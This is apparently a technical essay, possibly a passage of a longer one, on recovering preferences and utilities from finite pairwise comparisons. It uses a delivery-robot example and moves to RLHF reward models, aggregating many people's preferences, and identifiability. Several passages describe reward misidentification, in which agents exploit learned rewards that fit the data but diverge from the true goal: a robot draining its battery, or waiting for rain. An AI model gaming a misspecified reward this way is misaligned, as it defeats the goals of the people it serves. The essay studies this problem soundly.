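The list puts w between 1 and 2, and with that range the formula p − w·b determines the order of every pair but one, 65 in all. The exception is (3,2) against (0,0), because 3 − 2w is positive if w is below 1.5 and negative if w is above it. Maximum-margin fitting gives w = 1.5, which makes the two states equally good, but this tie comes from the fitting method and not from the owner.

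The formula combines several assumptions, and the designer can add them one at a time to see what each contributes.

| Assumptions, together with the list | Pairs settled, of 66 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| More parcels and fewer breakages are always better | 54 |
| Also, utility is a value for parcels minus a cost for breakages | 54 |
| Also, every parcel adds the same amount | 57 |
| Every breakage costs the same amount, but parcels may differ | 59 |
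| Every parcel adds the same and every breakage costs the same | 65 |

Separating parcels from breakages rules out some of the 91 orders but doesn't determine the order of any additional pair. The list contains no day with zero parcels and no day with two breakages, so we can't infer from it how much utility the first parcel adds or the second breakage subtracts. The order of every remaining pair depends on at least one of these two amounts. The formula is linear in both parcels and breakages, so it gives the first parcel the same value as the other parcels and the second breakage the same penalty as the first.

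For the robot with the sticking wheel, the formula gives going out a value of 2 − w, which is positive, so the robot should go. But an owner who thinks one parcel is hardly worth the trip might value the first parcel at 0.2, the second and third at 1 each, and an unbroken vase at 1.5. This owner would give the same list, but for them (2,1) is worth 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the robot should stay in its dock.

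The formula can be wrong about a second breakage in the same way. Suppose each parcel adds 1 to utility, the first breakage subtracts 1.5, and the second subtracts 5 because it leads to a formal complaint. Then (3,2) is worth −3.5, which is worse than (0,1), where one vase is broken and nothing is delivered. But the formula ranks (3,2) above (0,1) for every w that fits the list. None of the five ranked states tests how much a second breakage lowers utility, so fitting them all perfectly is no evidence that the formula gets this right.

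### Fitting every answer and learning nothing

Asking about more states should help, and with only twelve, the owner could rank them all. The owner can't do that if the state includes a continuous quantity, such as the robot's battery charge. Suppose the owner always prefers more charge, and the designer keeps asking about pairs of charge levels between 0 and 1. One might expect any utility function that fits all the answers to eventually approach the owner's preference.

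A utility function can fit every answer the designer gives and still be wrong about states nobody ranked. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) gives an example that applies directly to the battery. The learner's utility function falls linearly from 1 at zero charge to 0 at a charge of 1/k, then rises linearly to 1 at full charge. If the lowest charge the designer has asked about is 5%, the function with k = 20 fits every answer, but it rates a 2% charge as highly as a 62% charge and an empty battery as highly as a full one. If the designer then asks about 1%, the learner can switch to k = 100. As long as no question involves a completely empty battery, some k always fits, so the learner can keep rating an empty battery as highly as a full one.

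An earlier version of the same work, *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), proves a more drastic result. It applies to states described by any number of continuous features, each within a fixed range, and to any continuous preference a person has over them. There is always a sequence of continuous preferences, each fitting all the person's answers so far, that converges to indifference between all states.

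For the battery, one can build such a sequence by making the utility function oscillate. After each question, the function is given values that reproduce every answer so far at the charge levels the designer has asked about, and it swings up to 1 and down to 0 between each pair of neighbouring levels. As the questions fill the range from empty to full, the swings become narrower, and soon every charge level has both very good and very bad levels right next to it. The function is then useless for predicting a new answer, even though it still fits all the old ones.

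The result depends on what it means for preferences to converge. A sequence of preferences ≽ₙ converges to ≽* if two conditions hold:

1. Whenever x ≽* y, there are states xₙ and yₙ that approach x and y and satisfy xₙ ≽ₙ yₙ.
2. Whenever states xₙ and yₙ approach x and y, and xₙ ≽ₙ yₙ for infinitely many n, also x ≽* y.

Roughly, two preferences are close if each comparison in one also appears in the other after a slight adjustment to the states. With the oscillating functions, a slight adjustment can make either state in any pair the better one. The limit therefore has x ≽ y and y ≽ x for every pair, which is total indifference.

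If the designer had the answers to all the infinitely many questions, continuity would determine the entire preference. But the learner only ever has finitely many answers, and even if they are all correct, continuity alone does not limit how quickly the preference can change between the states they cover.

### When enough answers do determine the preference

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* also gives three conditions that exclude these failures when the state space meets a technical requirement, as ordinary ranges of numbers do.

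First, the designer must ask about a dense set of states, meaning that every state has members of the set arbitrarily close to it, and must eventually ask about every pair in the set.

The second condition is that every preference in the hypothesis class must be locally strict. Whenever x ≽ y, there must be states x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y, with x′ ≻ y′. This rules out an owner who is indifferent between all charges from 40% to 60%, because two charges in the middle of that range would still tie after any slight adjustment. Without such a condition, total indifference would fit any set of choices. A person who has to pick one of two states will pick one even if they don't care, so the learner can only infer that the chosen state is at least as good.

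The third condition is that the hypothesis class must be closed, meaning that if preferences in the class converge, their limit is also in the class. The battery example shows that the class of all locally strict preferences isn't closed. Each utility function in the example represents a locally strict preference, but in the limit an empty battery is at least as good as everything and a full battery is at least as good as an empty one, so the two tie. The limit isn't locally strict, because no small change to the two charge levels makes the emptier battery strictly better.

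Under these conditions, let P be the hypothesis class, and let ≽ₙ be any preference in P that fits the answers to the first n questions. If there is such a preference for every n, then there is exactly one preference ≽* in P for which

≽ₙ → ≽* as n → ∞,

and the limit is the same whichever ≽ₙ the learner picks at each stage. If the person really does choose according to a preference in P, the limit is that preference.

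The proof shows that the set of surviving hypotheses shrinks to a point.

1. Let Pₙ be the set of preferences in P that fit the first n answers. New answers can only remove preferences, so each set contains the next.
2. The set of all continuous relations between states is compact, which roughly means that nothing can escape from it in a limit. Each Pₙ is a closed part of it, so at least one preference belongs to every Pₙ and fits all the answers.
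3. Suppose two different preferences, A and B, both fit all the answers. Then for some x and y, A has x at least as good as y, while B has y strictly better.
4. Because A is locally strict, adjusting x and y slightly gives a pair that A ranks strictly. If the adjustment is small enough, B still ranks the pair the other way, because B is continuous.
5. Both strict rankings also hold for all states near this pair. Some of the states in the questions are among them, so the designer eventually asks about a pair on which A and B strictly disagree. Whatever the person answers, it contradicts A or B. So only one preference can fit everything.

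This test never applies to the oscillating functions, because the learner can replace them after each answer and their limit lies outside any class that satisfies the conditions.

The theorem doesn't help with the robot's original twelve states, because no preference over a finite set is locally strict. Every state is at least as good as itself, and since a state in a finite set has no neighbours, no slight adjustment can make this preference strict. Even if the theorem did apply, the designer would have to ask about every state, because the only dense subset of a finite set is the whole set.

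### Knowing which direction is better

The designer still needs a hypothesis class that satisfies the conditions, and the simplest way to get one is to know which changes are improvements. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers and colleagues explain why this works. If the owner has said that x is better than y, then any state that improves on x must be better than any state worse than y. One answer settles all these comparisons, just as (1,0) ≻ (2,1) settled (1,0) ≻ (2,2) for the robot.

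When the questions are dense, these regions eventually cover every strict preference. If x ≻ y, the designer has asked about a state slightly worse than x and another slightly better than y, and the first is still better than the second. A utility function that oscillates between them would have to decrease as the state improves, so the rule excludes it. The rule also excludes the utility function in the battery example, because it decreases as the charge rises from zero.

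Chambers and colleagues show that the theorem applies to the class of all continuous preferences that respect such a rule, provided the preferences meet a weak form of transitivity and every state has better and worse states close to it. The learner doesn't need to start with a formula for the utility function. If the owner's utility is linear, for example, the learner will still converge on it without assuming linearity.

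Such a rule isn't always available. *Preference Identification* gives the example of assigning children to schools, where the rule would require all families to rank the schools in the same order. The condition can also fail within a single person's preferences, as when an owner wants a quick delivery but not one that arrives before they get home.

Lotteries are an exception and don't need a common direction. If a person maximises expected utility over a finite set of outcomes and isn't indifferent between all of them, the conditions hold automatically. The learner needs only lotteries from a small region of the possible probabilities, because utilities that explain the choices there also determine all other choices.

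The class of all preferences that respect a direction is so flexible that the answers can fill gaps in the data but put few limits on a region the questions leave out, such as all days with two breakages. The questions therefore have to reach every part of the state space. A narrow class can extend the utility function to such a region, as the formula p − w·b did when it put a number on the second breakage. But the further a conclusion is from the data, the more it depends on the class, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply if the class doesn't contain the owner's true preference.

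The answers can sometimes reveal that the assumed class of preferences doesn't fit the person. Chambers and colleagues study the class of preferences that respect a known direction. They prove, under mild conditions, that as the answers accumulate, either no preference in the class fits them all or the set of those that fit becomes arbitrarily small. The designer doesn't have to assume that the person has a stable preference. But if some preferences in the class still fit, that only shows that the class is consistent with the answers so far.

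An example by Grodal (1974) shows that estimates can all be transitive while their limit isn't. In the limit, many different indifference curves meet at one point, so that point is exactly as good as each of several states that are not equally good. Indifference is then not transitive, though strict preference still is. The designer can avoid this by requiring that improving a feature by one unit always raises utility by at least one fixed amount and at most another.

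*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* also allows for people making mistakes. The designer draws the questions at random and picks the preference in the class that contradicts the fewest answers, as Kemeny's method does for a finite ranking. This estimate converges in probability to the person's true preference, as long as they are more likely to choose the better state than the worse one and exact ties are vanishingly rare in the questions. The designer doesn't need to know how often the person errs, or on which pairs.

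### The right preference with the wrong utility function

A learner can recover the owner's preference and still fail to recover a utility function for it. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, give an example in which the preference is correct from the start. The same thing can happen with the owner's five ranked states. Take the utilities 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and let the learner's nth estimate be 1 + u/n:

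| State | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0) | 5 | 1.4 | 1.004 | 1 |
| (2,0) | 4 | 1.3 | 1.003 | 1 |
| (3,1) | 3 | 1.2 | 1.002 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 1.1 | 1.001 | 1 |
| (2,1) | 1 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 1 |

Every estimate ranks the five states correctly and even gets the relative sizes of the gaps right, but the limit makes all five equally good. This happens because many utility functions represent the same preference, and nothing stops the learner from switching between them from one estimate to the next. Keeping the overall size of the numbers fixed doesn't prevent this. In the example by Chambers and colleagues, the utilities have constant length as a vector, and they still approach a constant function.

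Fixing the utilities of two states that the learner knows are not equally good does prevent this, which gives a known direction of improvement a second use. *Recovering Utility* studies lotteries over amounts of money, where the lottery may depend on the circumstances. More money is better, so the designer can set the utility of the smallest amount to 0 and of the largest to 1 without asking anyone. For a broad family of models, including expected utility, Chambers and colleagues then prove that if the estimated preferences converge to the true preference, the estimated utilities converge to the true utility. The result covers both the person's attitude to risk and the part of the model that describes how they treat uncertainty about the circumstances.

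For the robot, the rule about parcels and breakages makes (3,0) the best of the twelve states and (0,2) the worst. Setting their utilities to 1 and 0 rules out the drift towards a constant, but measuring the steps in between still requires gambles or some other cardinal information.

*Recovering Utility* also uses a scale that needs no gambles. Suppose two features, punctuality and care, each run from 0 to 1, and more of both is better. The utility of a state is the number t for which the owner considers the state as good as (t, t). If they consider a punctuality of 0.9 and a care of 0.4 as good as 0.5 for both, the state's utility is 0.5. Ordinary comparisons can determine this number because it depends only on which states the owner considers equally good. But these utilities are still only ordinal. The step from 0.5 to 0.6 may matter more or less to the owner than the step from 0.8 to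 0.9, so the robot can't use them to decide whether to climb the stairs.

### How many answers it takes

Convergence in the limit doesn't tell the designer whether a hundred answers are enough or a billion. *Recovering Utility* gives an error bound for the scale just described. It assumes that the designer draws n pairs of states at random from a space with d continuous features, and that the learner picks the utility function that agrees with the most answers. In the Lipschitz case, every utility function in the class also changes by at most κ when the state moves by one unit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is then at most

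C × [K√(V/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n)]^(1/D),

where C and K don't depend on the number of answers or on the owner's preference. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of questions for which the class can fit every possible combination of answers.

For the formula p − w·b, the VC dimension V is 1. The formula can give either answer to "(2,0) or (3,1)?", depending on whether w is above 1. But if the designer also asks "(3,1) or (1,0)?", one of the four combinations of answers would need w to be both below 1 and above 2. No two questions allow all four combinations, so V cannot be 2. By contrast, the class of all utilities that merely respect a direction has an infinite VC dimension when there are at least two features, because it can put any number of states in any order if none of them beats another on every feature. The bound therefore gives no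 guarantee for this class.

The theorem gives D = d in the Lipschitz case. Both terms in the brackets shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the guaranteed error takes 2^(2d) times as much data. That's 16 times as much for two features and about a million times as much for ten.

Random questions rarely expose a small error. Suppose two utility functions assign values that differ by Δ to some state. A question can distinguish the functions only if it compares a state near that one with a state whose utility lies between the two values. In d dimensions, the volume of a small region shrinks as the dth power of its width, so such questions quickly become rare as Δ shrinks.

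The published exponent appears to be too low. For a question to be useful, both of its states have to fall into small regions, each with a volume proportional to Δ^d, so the chance of a useful question is proportional to Δ^(2d). The paper's proof also gives Δ^(2d), although the lemma it is meant to prove has Δ^d. With the proof's exponent, D would be 2d.

| Features | Data needed to halve the guaranteed error, as stated | The same, using the exponent in the proof |
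|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 256 times |
| 5 | 1,024 times | about 1 million times |
| 10 | about 1 million times | about 1.1 trillion times |

Either way, this is an upper bound on the error, so it shows how much data is enough to guarantee a given accuracy in the worst case. The actual error may fall much faster. The theorem also assumes that the person's chance of choosing the better state stays above 50% by some fixed margin, however close the two states are. The Bradley–Terry model breaks this assumption, because under it that chance approaches 50% as the two states' utilities get closer.

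A related bound in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* shows how loose such guarantees can be. The bound allows for Bradley–Terry errors and covers people who maximise expected utility over lotteries. For lotteries over three outcomes, halving the guaranteed error takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much data. Yet once the best and worst outcomes are assigned utilities of 1 and 0, the only unknown is the utility of the middle outcome. If the person made no mistakes, their answers to seven well-chosen questions would locate it to within 0.01. Mistakes increase the number of questions needed, but by nowhere near a factor of a million each time the error is halved.

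### Linear utilities need far fewer answers

If the designer assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, the guarantees are much stronger. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* considers m features with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A comparison between two states depends only on the difference between their features. The weights define a plane through the origin, and which side the difference falls on determines which state is better. Learning to predict comparisons is therefore the same as learning to separate points with a plane, a standard problem in machine learning.

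With answers free of mistakes, the number needed to keep the share of wrong predictions below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is roughly proportional to

(m + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Halving the error takes roughly twice as much data, and so does doubling the number of features. The two errors aren't directly comparable, since one is the largest gap between two utility functions and the other is the share of wrong predictions. Even so, needing twice as much data instead of a million times as much shows how much a designer gains by assuming a linear utility function.

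When the person answering can make mistakes, the number of answers needed can grow exponentially with 1/ε. The paper proves this for error models that are continuous at zero, such as Bradley–Terry. The proof uses a case in which every question compares the same two nearly equal states. The person's answers are then almost random, so the learner needs a huge number of them to find out which state is better. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the paper's measure counts confusing two nearly equal states as a full mistake, even though it does little harm. If the questions are spread out well enough that near-ties are rare, the number of answers needed grows only polynomially.

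Predicting comparisons is also easier than finding the weights. Suppose an owner with w = 1.2 has ranked all twelve of the robot's states. The resulting 66 comparisons show only that w is between 1 and 1.5, so a learner that settles on 1.4 will predict every one correctly and still have the wrong weight. The error matters when there is risk. If the owner judges gambles by the expected value of p − w·b, the break-even chance of success on the staircase is (w − 1)/w, which is 17% for a w of 1.2 and 29% for a w of 1.4. With a 20% chance of success, the owner wants the robot to climb, but the learned weight implies that it shouldn't.

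The same paper proves that, for many distributions of questions, no reasonable number of answers is enough to recover the weights, even if the person never makes a mistake. Mistakes can help. Zhu and colleagues had shown that the weights can be learned if the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the questions vary enough in every direction, because the frequency of each answer then shows how large the difference in utility is. If the designer can choose the questions instead of drawing them at random, the designer can learn the weights efficiently whether or not the person makes mistakes.

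These prediction guarantees all apply to new questions from the same source as the old ones. If the designer's questions rarely involve two breakages, a learner can have a tiny overall error rate and still be wrong about nearly every day with two breakages. Assuming that utility is linear protects against this only if the assumption is true. It can easily be false, as it is for the owner who expects a formal complaint after the second breakage.

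### Going beyond the best example

Neural networks are much more flexible than a weighted sum, so the theory gives little reason to trust them far from their data. Some early experiments were still encouraging. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called T-REX, which starts with demonstrations of a task, such as an Atari game, ranked from worst to best. It trains a network to give the better demonstration in each pair a higher total reward, using the same logistic formula as Bradley–Terry, and then trains an agent to maximise this learned reward.

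The agents often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration, which they could not have done by imitation alone. The network had evidently learned some difference between bad and mediocre play that also separated mediocre play from good play. Many games have such a difference, because a player who gets further usually scores more.

A ranking can't show which difference between states matters if several differences always occur together. Suppose that on all the days the owner has ranked, the robot used more battery whenever it delivered more parcels. A network that rewards battery use would reproduce the ranking perfectly and also predict the owner's opinion of any ordinary new day. A robot trained on this reward might drive in circles until its battery was empty.

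*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2023) found this sort of failure in practice. Its learned reward functions predicted preferences in test data with very little error, but agents that optimised them moved into states unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low. Irrelevant features, mistakes in the stated preferences and missing information about the state all made the problem worse. T-REX's success is therefore evidence that extrapolation can work when the ranked examples show what matters, but good predictions on similar examples don't establish that the ranked examples show this. Reward models for language models have a similar problem on unfamiliar inputs.

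### Features the owner never considered

So far, the owner and the robot have both described each day using only p and b. In practice, the robot's sensors record far more, including some things the owner never thought about when ranking. The owner's state (3,0) therefore covers many of the robot's states, including some in which the robot has parked across a fire exit.

Suppose the robot's description adds one yes-or-no feature, whether it blocked the exit. There are now 24 states and 276 pairs. The simplest assumption is that the new feature doesn't matter, since the owner never mentioned it. The robot would then be indifferent between blocking the exit and leaving it clear, although the owner never expressed that indifference.

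The owner more plausibly had ordinary days in mind, with the exit clear. Suppose the formula p − w·b holds on those days, and that blocking the exit changes the utility of every day by the same unknown amount. The formula still settles 65 of the 66 pairs of days with a clear exit and 65 of the 66 pairs with a blocked one, but it settles none of the 144 pairs that mix the two. Assuming that a blocked exit is always worse settles 77 of these, which leaves 69 open pairs in total, compared with one before the new feature. The assumptions about parcels and breakages are as strong as before, but they don't determine how many parcels a clear exit is worth.

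Ranking more days wouldn't teach the designer anything about the exit if the owner looks only at counts of parcels and breakages. Photographs would help only if the owner noticed the exit in them.

One way to fill such a gap is to work out what the owner would think of the new feature from other things they are known to care about. This is the approach that de Font-Reaulx proposes for the value generalization problem. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is its value in itself plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

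V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + ... + Impact(o, xₙ).

The impact on each outcome x is the expected value of x happening or not happening if o occurs, minus the same expected value if o does not occur. Suppose the owner doesn't care about exits as such, so r is zero. On the owner's scale, someone being trapped in a fire is as bad as losing a million parcels. If blocking the exit for the day raises the chance of this from one in a million to three in a million, its impact is

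−1,000,000 × (3/1,000,000 − 1/1,000,000) = −2.

A day with three parcels and a blocked exit is then worth 3 − 2 = 1, the same as (1,0). The learner places this unranked state using a value the owner holds and a fact about fires, even though the owner was never asked about exits.

De Font-Reaulx argues that a plain utility function makes it impossible to infer further preferences from known ones, because it records how much someone values an outcome but not why. In his example, a learner sees that Miriam gets a flu vaccination. The learner can infer that she also wants to avoid the flu in other ways if it learns that she wants the vaccination in order to avoid the flu, but not if it learns only that she finds being vaccinated rewarding.

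However, the method needs a lot of information that isn't in the ranking, such as the figure of a million parcels. If that figure were ten million, the penalty for a blocked exit would be 20 parcels instead of 2. The learner also needs accurate probabilities for rare events, and it's unclear whose beliefs it should use. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it has little effect on their health, and he leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. The same problem arises if the owner wrongly thinks nobody ever uses the fire exit, because a learner that used the owner's beliefs would assign no penalty to blocking it.

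Different descriptions also undermine the convergence guarantees, because these depend on which states count as close together. Suppose the robot compares days by photographs, with completely different pictures a distance of 1 apart. A photograph with the exit blocked at the edge may be only 0.01 away from one with the exit clear. If the designer assumes that utility changes by at most 10 parcels per unit of distance, the two days can't differ in utility by more than a tenth of a parcel, whatever the owner says. Utility can change abruptly between similar photographs even when it changes smoothly in the terms the owner would use.

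The questions have the same problem. A set of days that covers every combination of parcels and breakages may cover only a tiny part of the space of possible photographs. The designer could raise the limit on how fast utility changes, but a more flexible class of utility functions needs more answers, and a photograph has thousands of features. A description closer to the owner's own would need far fewer answers, but the robot would again be unable to see the exit.

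## How RLHF meets the same problem

Each state of a chatbot is a piece of text, and almost any detail of the text might matter to the reader, so the designers can't describe a state with two numbers. RLHF therefore doesn't use a list of features. Instead, people compare responses, and a neural network already trained on a huge amount of text learns from these comparisons how to score responses.

### From comparisons to a trained model

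The first large experiments used video clips. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted and learned to maximise the rewards that a network predicted.
2. People watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one.
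3. The network adjusted its predicted rewards to fit all the comparisons so far.

A clip's score was the sum of its predicted rewards, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a human would prefer one to the other. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well on simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. One simulated robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

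Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames instead of clips on the robotics tasks, but they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. This is discouraging for anyone who, like the robot's designer, wants to learn from isolated states. A clip takes longer to judge, but it shows the direction of movement.

OpenAI used the same idea to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

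1. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the model produced several responses and a contractor ranked them. A reward model learned to score the higher-ranked responses above the lower-ranked ones.
3. The language model answered prompts from another set of about 31,000, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to raise the reward model's scores. A penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from the model in step 1.

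The contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. For a prompt x, the reward model r minimises

−[2/(K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where the sum covers all the pairs, y₁ is the preferred response in each, and σ is the logistic function. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a long ranking from counting more than a short one.

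The pairs from one ranking of K responses overlap heavily, since each response appears in K − 1 of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together stopped the overfitting. The formula still treats each pair as a separate answer, just as Bradley–Terry would if fitted to the ten pairs in the robot owner's list.

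The training worked well. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) still describes RLHF as the dominant way to align language models with human preferences. Human comparisons are most useful where there is no correct answer to check against. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and pointed out that choosing the better poem is very different from checking who is president of the United States. People also compare finished models on Chatbot Arena. In preference-based training, the judge can be a person or an AI system, and *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) allows for both. An AI judge makes comparisons cheaper, but if it only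 picks the better of two responses, its answers are still ordinal.

### The robot's list and the preference dataset

Each part of the robot's problem has a counterpart in RLHF.

| Learning from the owner's list | RLHF for a language model |
|---|---|
| A state, such as (2,1) | A prompt together with a response |
| State space: 12 states | Every possible response to every possible prompt |
| Ranked set: 5 states | The responses in the preference dataset |
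| Utility function | Reward model |
| Hypothesis class, such as p − w·b | The functions that training can reach from the pretrained network |
| Choosing an action | Training the language model to score well |

The two differ most in their hypothesis classes. The robot's designer can read the formula, see that it penalizes the second breakage as much as the first, and change it if that seems wrong. A large network can represent many different scoring rules that fit the same comparisons, and its pretraining influences which one it learns. InstructGPT's reward model started as a copy of the language model from step 1, with the last layer replaced so that it gave a single score. It could therefore treat two differently worded apologies as similar before it had seen any comparisons. Nobody wrote down which similarities it should use, so its designers can't check them the way the robot's designer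 can check the formula.

The reward model also has to estimate strength of preference, although people judge most pairs only once. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, standard RLHF relies on the model to do this by generalising between comparisons. Suppose that, across thousands of prompts, people choose a correct response over one with a small arithmetic error 70% of the time. A network that treats these pairs as similar will learn a reward gap of about 0.85, the log-odds of 70%, even if nobody judged any pair twice. As with the obvious spelling error, that gap may have little to do with how much the mistake matters.

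### Every prompt has its own zero point

Each term in the InstructGPT formula compares two responses to the same prompt. Suppose we add a number c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, and choose a different number for each prompt. The differences stay the same:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

With 33,000 prompts, the comparisons leave 33,000 zero points undetermined, one per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by a single constant so that the contractors' example responses scored 0 on average. This sets the overall level of the scores, but not the level of one prompt's scores relative to another's. More comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't set those relative levels, because they don't link one prompt's responses to another's.

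This is harmless for the training in step 3. The prompt is fixed before the language model responds, and c(x) adds the same amount to the score of every possible response, so the best response stays the best. The offsets matter when someone compares scores across prompts. For example, a company might send every response that scores below 0 to a human reviewer. Some prompts could then fill the reviewer's queue with good responses because of an offset that no comparison tested.

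Utility offsets between situations matter even more if the agent can influence which situation it faces. Suppose the robot's owner compares dry days only with dry days and wet days only with wet days. A utility function that adds 10 to every wet day still fits all the answers. The robot will deliver as the owner would like on any given day, but if it can choose when to deliver, it will wait for rain.

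The designer can connect the circuits with an assumption. For example, if p − w·b holds in all weather, a day that ends in (2,0) is equally good wet or dry. But if the designer adds an unknown term for rain, the data can't determine it, because it cancels out of every comparison the owner makes. A reward model also scores every response to every prompt, so it has to put each prompt at some level. Features that vary between responses to the same prompt can help determine these levels if they matter in the same way for every prompt. The effect of features that belong to the prompt alone comes from the network and its training.

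Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips that generally began in different situations, so people were also comparing the situations. With language models, people could do this by comparing responses to different prompts, but the questions would be odd. For example, it's hard to say whether a good poem is better than a mediocre answer about tax.

### Many people and one score

The robot has one owner, while a preference dataset usually combines the answers of many people. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which limits how well any reward model could predict their choices. The limit depends on how the disagreement is spread. If every pair of responses were equally divisive, 84% of contractors would choose the more popular one, so a perfect model would be right 84% of the time. If contractors were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on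 the rest, it would be right only 72.6% of the time. The actual reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had learned from, so they may have been close to the limit or more than ten percentage points below it.

Some of the variation comes from the instructions. The contractors had to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the same person could reasonably rank the same two responses differently in the two tasks.

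Combining people's answers also violates the reward model's Bradley–Terry assumption. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a family of models may explain every individual's choices but not the population's. Suppose everyone rates x above y by 1, while half of them rate y above z by 3 and the other half rate z above y by 1. Each person follows Bradley–Terry exactly. Together, they choose x over y 73% of the time and y over z 61% of the time. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, these two figures would imply that x beats z 81% of the time. The true figure is 74%, so no single set of scores can match all three percentages.

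The same paper shows that a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, is the only way of combining people's rewards that always leads to a well-defined problem. Each person's rewards include an unknown constant. In a weighted sum these constants only shift the total, but the result of a rule such as "maximise the reward of the least satisfied person" would depend on them.

Gölz and colleagues say the single reward model describes a "mythical user", and ask whether the usual procedure at least gives people a high average utility. They assume that each person has a utility u(x) between 0 and 1 for each response x, and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The larger β is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

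Here is an example based on theirs, with β = 10. A firm runs delivery robots and must decide whether they should ring the doorbell. For 32% of customers, who would otherwise miss their parcels, ringing is worth 1 and silence 0. The other 68% slightly prefer silence, which is worth 0.1 to them, while ringing is worth 0. Customers in the first group nearly always choose ringing, and those in the second choose silence 73% of the time. The votes split evenly, so the reward model gives both options the same score. Yet the average utility is 0.32 for ringing and 0.07 for silence.

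The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. The first group's preference is ten times as strong as the second group's, but it moves the group's choices only about twice as far from 50–50. If one person answered the same question many times, we could invert the curve to recover the strength of their preference, but we can't do this for an average over people whose preferences we don't know.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

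(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

even with unlimited people. This is about 1.1 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. Asking each person several questions could help in principle, because a method could then notice which answers tend to come from the same people. The standard reward model doesn't use this information.

RLHF can do far worse than this limit because of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Suppose there are three responses, and β is 10 again. Almost everyone rates c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but three people in ten thousand rate b at 1 and both a and c at 0. If the dataset compares a and b with c tens of thousands of times as often as with each other, the reward model scores a and b almost entirely by how often they beat c. Both rarely do, but b gets the higher score because the few people who prefer it make it win slightly more often. This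 wouldn't matter if the language model could give c, which scores highest. But if the starting model almost never produces c and the penalty prevents it from learning to, training favors b over a, even though a's average rating is over 300 times b's.

These numbers are extreme because they describe worst cases, and the proofs consider one prompt at a time. The proofs also assume that one person's 0.1 is comparable with another's, which comparisons alone can't establish. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the best possible guarantee in this framework. It looks for a way of responding that no alternative within the same limit on drift would beat more than half the time, rather than giving each response a score.

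When people couldn't compare two clips, Christiano and colleagues let them say so, and then left those pairs out of the data. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), Drago, Mussi and colleagues argue that such answers can be informative. If the robot's owner can't choose between (3,1) and (1,0), they may have two separate goals and no fixed rate of exchange between them. Drago and colleagues therefore give each option a separate utility for each goal, and add incomparability as a possible answer. They prove that with two or more goals, no model that treats incomparability sensibly at the extremes can keep the fitting problem convex, so a learner can get stuck on a poor solution.

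### What unlimited comparisons would leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what a learner could not identify even with infinitely many answers from one person. It covers agents that act over many steps and receive a reward at each. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if they would produce exactly the same data, and this is a problem only if they would lead the agent to behave differently.

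| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains open, apart from steps that never occur |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping |
| Choices between lotteries over whole histories | Potential shaping and the unit |
| Error-free comparisons of any stretches | At least the unit, and in some environments much more |
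| Error-free comparisons of whole histories | At least potential shaping and the unit |

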